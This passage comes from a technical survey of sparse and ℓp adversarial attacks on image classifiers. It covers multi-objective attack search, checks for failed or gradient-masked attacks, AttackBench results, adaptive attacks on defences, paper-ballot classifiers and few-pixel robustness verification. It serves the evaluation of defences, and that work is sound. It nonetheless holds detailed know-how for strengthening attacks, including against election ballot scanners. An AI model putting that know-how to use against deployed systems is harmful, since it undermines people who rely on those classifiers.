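One perturbation dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of perturbations that no other perturbation dominates, so improving on one goal from any point on the front means doing worse on another. In the first linear example, the five caps in the κ = 0 column form the front between the count and the largest change.

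Minimising the count plus c times the largest change can find all five of these points as c rises from below 5 to above 61, because each extra changed value reduces the largest change by less than the one before. Class B has no such pattern. The table gives the highest margin class B can reach with each count.

| Values changed | Which values | Highest margin for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
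| 2 | 4, 5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2.1 |

The three-value solution is on the Pareto front, since nothing reaches 0.9 with fewer changes, but an attacker who minimises the number of changed values minus c times the margin will never choose it. Three values score at least as well as two only if 0.8c ≥ 1, which requires c to be at least 1.25, and at least as well as four only if 1.2c ≤ 1, which requires c to be at most 0.83. No c meets both conditions, so as c rises the attacker goes directly from changing two values to changing four.

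Setting a threshold solves the problem, as it did in the cosine example. If the attacker adds the clipped loss with κ = 0.9, c · max(0.9 − margin, 0), to the count, the three-value solution has the lowest total for every c above 1.25. The attacker traces the front by varying κ instead of the penalty weight.

Evolutionary attacks search for the whole front in one run. They keep a population of candidates, as the one-pixel attack does, but select those that few others dominate. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, begin with three goals: a low probability for the true class, few changed values and a small ℓ2 size. They then drop the count, arguing that it often rises and falls with the ℓ2 size. But in the linear example, the change with the smallest ℓ2 size alters all five values, so fronts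 computed without the count can't show how sparsity trades off against the other goals.

Plots for seven images show the true class's probability falling as the perturbation's ℓ2 size grows. The perturbation chosen for each image is the successful one with the smallest ℓ1 size. On a ResNet-101, these perturbations produced wrong answers with probabilities from 22.9% to 57.5%. The attack does not require any of these probabilities, because it lowers the true class's probability without targeting a particular wrong class.

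Ordinary dominance also protects useless solutions. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) starts its population with the unchanged image included, and notes that this image would stay on the edge of the front throughout, since no perturbation is smaller. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, measured the harm. They replaced ordinary dominance with three rules:

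- a successful perturbation beats a failed one;
- of two successful ones, the smaller wins;
- of two failed ones, the one with the lower loss wins.

With the modified dominance rules, targeted attacks on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 83% to 87% of attempts, depending on whether the network had a noise defence. With ordinary dominance, they succeeded on only 8% to 9%. The success rate of untargeted attacks hardly changed. The attack keeps only two candidates at a time, so one small, useless perturbation takes up half the population. A larger population might be less affected.

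Apart from ties, these rules rank all perturbations in a single order, so no Pareto front remains. The attack returns one answer, as does σ-zero, whose loss also ranks every success ahead of every failure. This suits an evaluator who needs only the smallest successful perturbation.

### Which combinations have been measured

There is good data on pairs of requirements. Carlini and Wagner measured how the target class affects each size, and Imtiaz and colleagues varied the count and the cap together, with and without a random target. The data on confidence is weaker. Imtiaz and colleagues set no κ, Zhu and colleagues fixed it at 0 for their untargeted attacks, and Song and Jung used a single high value for GreedyFool in an untargeted test. None of these studies varied the target class, κ and the count together, so the full table for a real network appears to be missing.

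An evaluator could produce one by running a minimum-count attack for several target classes at each of several values of κ, with κ scaled to the model's margins on clean images. The linear example suggests looking first at hard targets with a high κ, where the count may rise sharply or the attack may find no solution. Any perturbation that meets a high κ also meets every lower one. If the attack changes 40 values at κ = 5 but 45 at κ = 2, its search missed a sparser solution at κ = 2, and the evaluator can replace the 45 with 40.

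## Checking that the attack has not missed something

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the search went wrong. An evaluator can often tell which by running the attack in cases where the right result is obvious and by examining the images it saves. The first three checks below need only a few images, so it makes sense to run them before the full evaluation.

| Check | Symptom | Usual cause |
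|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the limit on the perturbation | Success stays below 100%, or accuracy rises as the limit grows | The search is failing |
| 2. Record the largest gradient entry at every step | It is exactly 0 | Rounding, often in the softmax |
| 3. Repeat the attack with a second loss | Robust accuracy falls sharply | The first loss gives poor directions |
| 4. Round to whole pixel values and classify again | Some successes disappear | The attack stopped at the decision boundary |
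| 5. Count the changes in the saved image | The count differs from the attack's own | Tiny changes, the wrong unit or a lossy file format |
| 6. Confirm the class and confidence on the saved image | Another class wins, or the margin is below κ | The loss measured something weaker than the requirement |

### Removing the limit

Without a limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the image with any other. An untargeted attack should then succeed on every input, as long as the classifier gives some valid image a different label. For a targeted attack with a confidence requirement, the evaluator first needs a valid image that the classifier assigns to class t with a margin of at least κ. A clean photograph of that class often works. If the evaluator finds no such image, a failure doesn't show that the attack is flawed, because κ may be out of reach.

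Running the attack with a large limit can be as revealing as running it with none. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a published defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this limit. Its developers had taken the fall in accuracy as the limit grew as evidence that their gradients were sound.

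The defence combined several networks, and its code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in a row. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched the loss to the clipped logit margin. With perturbations limited to 0.031, these changes reduced accuracy to less than 20%, compared with the 57% the developers had reported. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points and kept any successful example found along the way.

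### Two losses on ballot classifiers

Zero gradients can also occur in models without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell filled ballot bubbles from empty ones and attacked them with Auto-PGD under an ℓ∞ limit. They trained each network once on plain bubbles and once on a combined set that included ambiguous marks. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for some of these networks.

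| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, plain | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20, plain | Logit margin | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, combined | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, combined | Logit margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, combined | Cross-entropy | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
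| VGG-16, combined | Logit margin | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT, combined | Cross-entropy | 100 | 50.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| CaiT, combined | Logit margin | 100 | 50.0 | 9.2 | 0 |

With cross-entropy loss, the attack fails the first check on both ResNet-20 networks. For the one trained on the combined set, measured accuracy even rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the perturbation limit grows. True accuracy under attack cannot rise this way, because any perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. An evaluator who sees such a rise can count the perturbations that succeeded at the smaller limit as successes at the larger one, but the attack still needs to be fixed.

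To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of ordinary PGD and recorded the largest absolute gradient entry at each step. On the ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. In one example from this network, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The second class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer returned 0, which made the gradient zero too. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient. Starting from a random point does not always fix the problem, because the gradient can vanish again after the first step.

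With only two classes, the comparison isolates this cause unusually well. If M is the correct class's margin, the attacker's cross-entropy is

log p_y = −log(1 + exp(−M))

This loss always increases with M, and its gradient, (1 − p_y)∇M, has the same direction as ∇M. Under an ℓ∞ limit, Auto-PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and whether the loss has improved, so in exact arithmetic it would take the same steps with either loss. If the starting points and settings are also the same, any difference must come from rounding. The CaiT rows, where the two losses nearly agree, fit this explanation.

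Mahmood and colleagues call their margin loss a version of the DLR, but they dropped the denominator because it contains the third-largest logit, which a two-class network doesn't have. Using the second-largest logit instead would have made the loss constant on correctly classified images, a problem the targeted DLR avoids with its averaged denominator. Without the denominator, the loss is the plain logit margin, so results labelled "DLR" in such a study can't be used to judge whether the denominator helps in other settings.

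*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* uses the same two-class loss for the same reason. With cross-entropy at the full budget, one model, a CaiT network, kept 1.7% accuracy, or 17 of 1,000 images. The margin loss reduced this to 0%. Either rounding or a difference in settings must account for those 17 images.

The researchers also tuned their attacks on the unlimited case. They adjusted the number of steps, the step size and the random start until accuracy reached zero at the largest budget, then kept those settings for the smaller budgets. This rules out a completely broken attack, but settings that work without a limit aren't necessarily the best for a tight one.

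A gradient can also pass the second check and still be useless. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input alter which outputs are kept, so the predictions jump and the gradient is a poor predictor of how the model behaves a short distance away. Changing the loss may not help against such a model. A search that needs only scores or labels, such as Sparse-RS, is a better test.

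### Comparing attacks with equal effort

An attack can fail because of its code as well as its loss. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, measures how much the code matters. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six libraries and the original developers. The paper reports 815 experiments, but the 510 it lists on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet add up to 650.

Each attack may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Beyond that limit, the benchmark returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can't improve. The benchmark also keeps the smallest successful perturbation found at any point, because some implementations return only their last one. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget use some of their passes to search for the smallest budget that works.

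The optimality score compares an attack with the best result that any tested attack achieved on each image. Let A be the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, and A* the area under the curve of those best results. With a clean accuracy of ρ and a size ε₀ at which the best curve reaches zero, the score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Suppose ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 20 changed values, A is 9 and A* is 6. The score is (18 − 9)/(18 − 6) = 75%. The areas correspond to average perturbations of 10 and 6.7 values on the images that the model classifies correctly.

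On this measure, σ-zero is the strongest ℓ0 attack in the benchmark, averaging 98.4% over five CIFAR-10 models and 99.8% over four ImageNet models. FMN came second on CIFAR-10 with 85.3%. PGD-ℓ0 scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10 and 39.2% on ImageNet.

σ-zero can score near 100% without nearly always finding the true minimum. The reference comes from only six ℓ0 implementations, including σ-zero itself, and the benchmark leaves out gradient-free searches. Several of the benchmark's researchers also worked on σ-zero. A single hard image can inflate the score, because ε₀ has to be large enough for every image. If ε₀ in the example were 1,000 and the areas stayed the same, an attack whose perturbations were still 50% larger than the best would score 99.7%. The benchmark also ran only untargeted attacks without a confidence requirement.

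With no limit on perturbation size, VFGA, a fast ℓ0 attack, succeeded on 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images but only 63.6% of ImageNet images. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash, including one in a library's projection step for the ℓ0 version of FMN.

The largest puzzle concerns two implementations of Auto-PGD on ImageNet:

| Limit | AdvLib version | Original version |
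|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 95.9% | 36.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 97.0% | 39.1% |

The original version used cross-entropy, while AdvLib, a library of attacks, uses the DLR by default. Cinà and colleagues didn't run either implementation with both losses, so their results don't show whether the loss caused the gap of almost 60 points. The two versions also had similar scores on CIFAR-10, where a better loss should have helped too.

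Other settings can cause gaps of this size. A third version of Auto-PGD, from the ART library, scored about 26% on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ1 limit, while the original scored 90.9%. The researchers traced the gap to the number of random starts, which was five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets.

Implementations of the same attack can differ enormously, and the loss may be part of the reason on ImageNet. To measure how much the loss contributes, an evaluator has to change only the loss within one implementation and keep the starting points, steps and budget search the same.

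### Checking the saved image

Rounding a pixel value to a whole colour level moves it by at most half a level, or 1/510. To first order, it can therefore lower the target's margin by at most

(1/510) × the sum of the margin's absolute slopes over the changed values

Rounding doesn't affect unchanged values, because they already lie on whole levels. If a sparse attack changes 20 values and each slope is at most 4, rounding reduces the margin by at most 0.16, so a κ of 0.2 should protect the result. If a dense attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and the average slope is 0.5, rounding could reduce the margin by up to 3.0.

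If only the number of changes is limited, the attacker can avoid most of this loss by rounding each changed value in the direction that helps the attack. This may enlarge each change by up to one level, but the number of changes stays the same. With an ℓ∞ limit, rounding outwards can break the limit. Several studies use a limit of 0.031, which is 7.9 levels. A change of that size rounds to 8, just outside the limit, so the evaluator has to round it down to 7. Writing the limit as 8/255 avoids the problem.

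The changes have to be counted in the saved file. Rounding removes a change of 0.0015, which is 0.38 of a level, so a reported count of 50 can fall to 30. JPEG compression or resizing can also raise the count, since either may slightly alter almost every pixel. The safest method is to save the image without loss, load it again and compare its whole-number values with those of the original file. The evaluator can then count both the colour values that differ and the pixels that contain at least one such value.

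Finally, the evaluator runs the loaded image through the complete system, including any resizing or denoising, and checks that t has the largest logit by a margin of at least κ, or checks the log-odds if the requirement is a probability. It also helps to run the original image again as a control. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a randomised MNIST classifier that misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. For such a system, the evaluator should classify each final image many times and compare its error rate with that of the original.

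Results for each class can show failures that are not visible in an average. In the 2026 election study, the robust accuracy of many networks levelled off at 50%, often because the attack had made the network classify every empty bubble as filled but no filled bubble as empty. A dishonest ballot printer needs only the first kind of error, so against that attacker such a network had a robust accuracy of 0%.

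Some adversarial examples must still work after being printed, as well as after being saved to a file. The same study printed and scanned its adversarial examples. At an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, the digital attack had reduced a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16 to 0% accuracy, but both networks classified all the printed versions correctly. The CaiT network's accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%.

These printed results don't show that the ResNet-20 and the VGG-16 are safe. A budget of 255/255 allows any image, yet half of the printed examples still failed against each of the three neural networks. The search had not taken the printer and scanner into account. In the 2025 study, Mahmood and colleagues state that their attacks used only the classifier's weights, even though a denoising network processed every scan before the classifier received it.

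### When a defence changes the training loss

An attack that works on ordinary networks may not suit a new defence. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being evaluated. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Most of the original papers already included adaptive attacks, but these were often reused attacks that had worked against an earlier defence.

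The attack loss needs a fresh look whenever a defence changes the training loss, because training determines what the outputs mean and how large they are. One of the 13 defences replaces the usual training loss with a distance. Each class i has a fixed point μ_i, and the network learns to turn an image into a list of features g(x) close to the point for its class:

½‖g(x) − μ_y‖₂

The classifier predicts the class with the nearest point. To run standard attacks, the developers used the negative distances as softmax logits. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which gives the wrong classes probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard attacks with cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%.

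Dividing the logits by a constant, the remedy for defensive distillation, lowered this only to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to a wrong class's point,

‖g(x) − μ_t‖₂²

once for each wrong class. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. Since they introduced the new loss and the separate targets together, the loss may not deserve all the credit. They leave open whether the logit margin would have worked as well.

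The distance loss also has a weakness, because it leaves out the other classes. Suppose one image's features are 3 from the target's point and 2 from the correct class's, and another's are 4 from the target's and 5 from the correct class's. The loss is lower for the first image, even though the model still classifies it correctly. Subtracting the smallest squared distance to any other class's point from the loss would rank the two images properly. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if better values always mean a stronger attack, and found that several of the original evaluations used losses without this property.

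Another of the 13 defences was built to resist sparse attacks. It compresses each image to its strongest frequency components, reconstructs it and classifies the result. Its developers reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed. That figure was implausible because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to change how a person labels the image.

The developers had built adversarial examples on an undefended network and then passed them through the compression. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the gradient calculation and ran Carlini and Wagner's elimination attack on the whole system. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

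### Lower bounds for few-pixel changes

An attack can pass every check and still miss a smaller perturbation, which only a proof can rule out. An exact verifier decides whether changing at most t pixels of a given image can change the predicted class. An MNIST image has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six, so the verifier can't check each set separately.

CoVerD, a verifier by Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, checks larger sets instead:

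1. Choose a collection of larger pixel sets such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them.
2. For each larger set, let all its pixels take any value, and use a fast approximate method to try to prove that the answer can't change.
3. If the proof fails, split the set into smaller ones and try again.
4. If a set with only t pixels still fails, use a slow exact solver.

A proof for a set of 34 pixels covers all 46,376 sets of four pixels within it. In one MNIST run with t = 4, CoVerD started with 292,561 sets of about 34 pixels on average. It called the fast method 659,326 times and finished in 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs. In harder tests with five or six pixels, CoVerD reached an answer within five hours in 73% of cases. Some six-pixel proofs took less than 42 minutes.

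*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) improved the fast method. The new version allows only t pixels in a large set to change at once, whereas the older one allowed all of them to. For a linear function, the worst case is then the sum of the t largest contributions, as in the greedy rule for a single rival class. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The tests covered the same numbers of pixels as before. Each additional pixel multiplies the number of possible sets by more than 100, so a threefold speedup may not be enough to cover one more pixel.

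Exact verification also works only for fairly small networks. Certificates based on randomised smoothing apply to any classifier, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) says they scale to larger models and datasets. A smoothed classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer.

When the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels, the random alteration can hide most of the image. Suppose each copy of an MNIST image shows only 45 of its 784 pixels. If an attacker changes four pixels, at least one of them is visible in 21% of copies, so the correct class's share of the votes can fall by at most 21 percentage points. A share above 71% therefore stays above half, and the answer can't change. The share has to exceed 88% for eight changed pixels and 98% for 11. For 12, even a 100% share is not enough. Showing fewer pixels extends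 the guarantee to more changed pixels but makes the image harder to classify.

The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the vote share is estimated from a sample. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so an evaluator can't combine it with an attack on the original network to bound the true minimum from both sides.

The gap between exact proofs and attacks is easiest to judge on MNIST. Verifiers can prove robustness to changes of up to six pixels, while σ-zero changed a median of 9 pixels on one robust model and 16 on another. If both results held for the same network, the smallest successful change for a typical image would lie between 7 and 16 pixels, but the networks differ, so this is only a rough guide. The gap is wider on ImageNet, where σ-zero changes a median of 5 to 23 colour values on the models described earlier and these exact verifiers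 have no results.

A verifier can also test the attack. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen list exact one-pixel results for a small CIFAR-10 network that classified 70 of the first 100 test images correctly. Of those, 61 withstand every possible change to one pixel, so a perfect one-pixel attack would break exactly the other nine. If an evaluator's attack breaks only seven, it has missed two, and it is probably missing adversarial examples on larger networks too.
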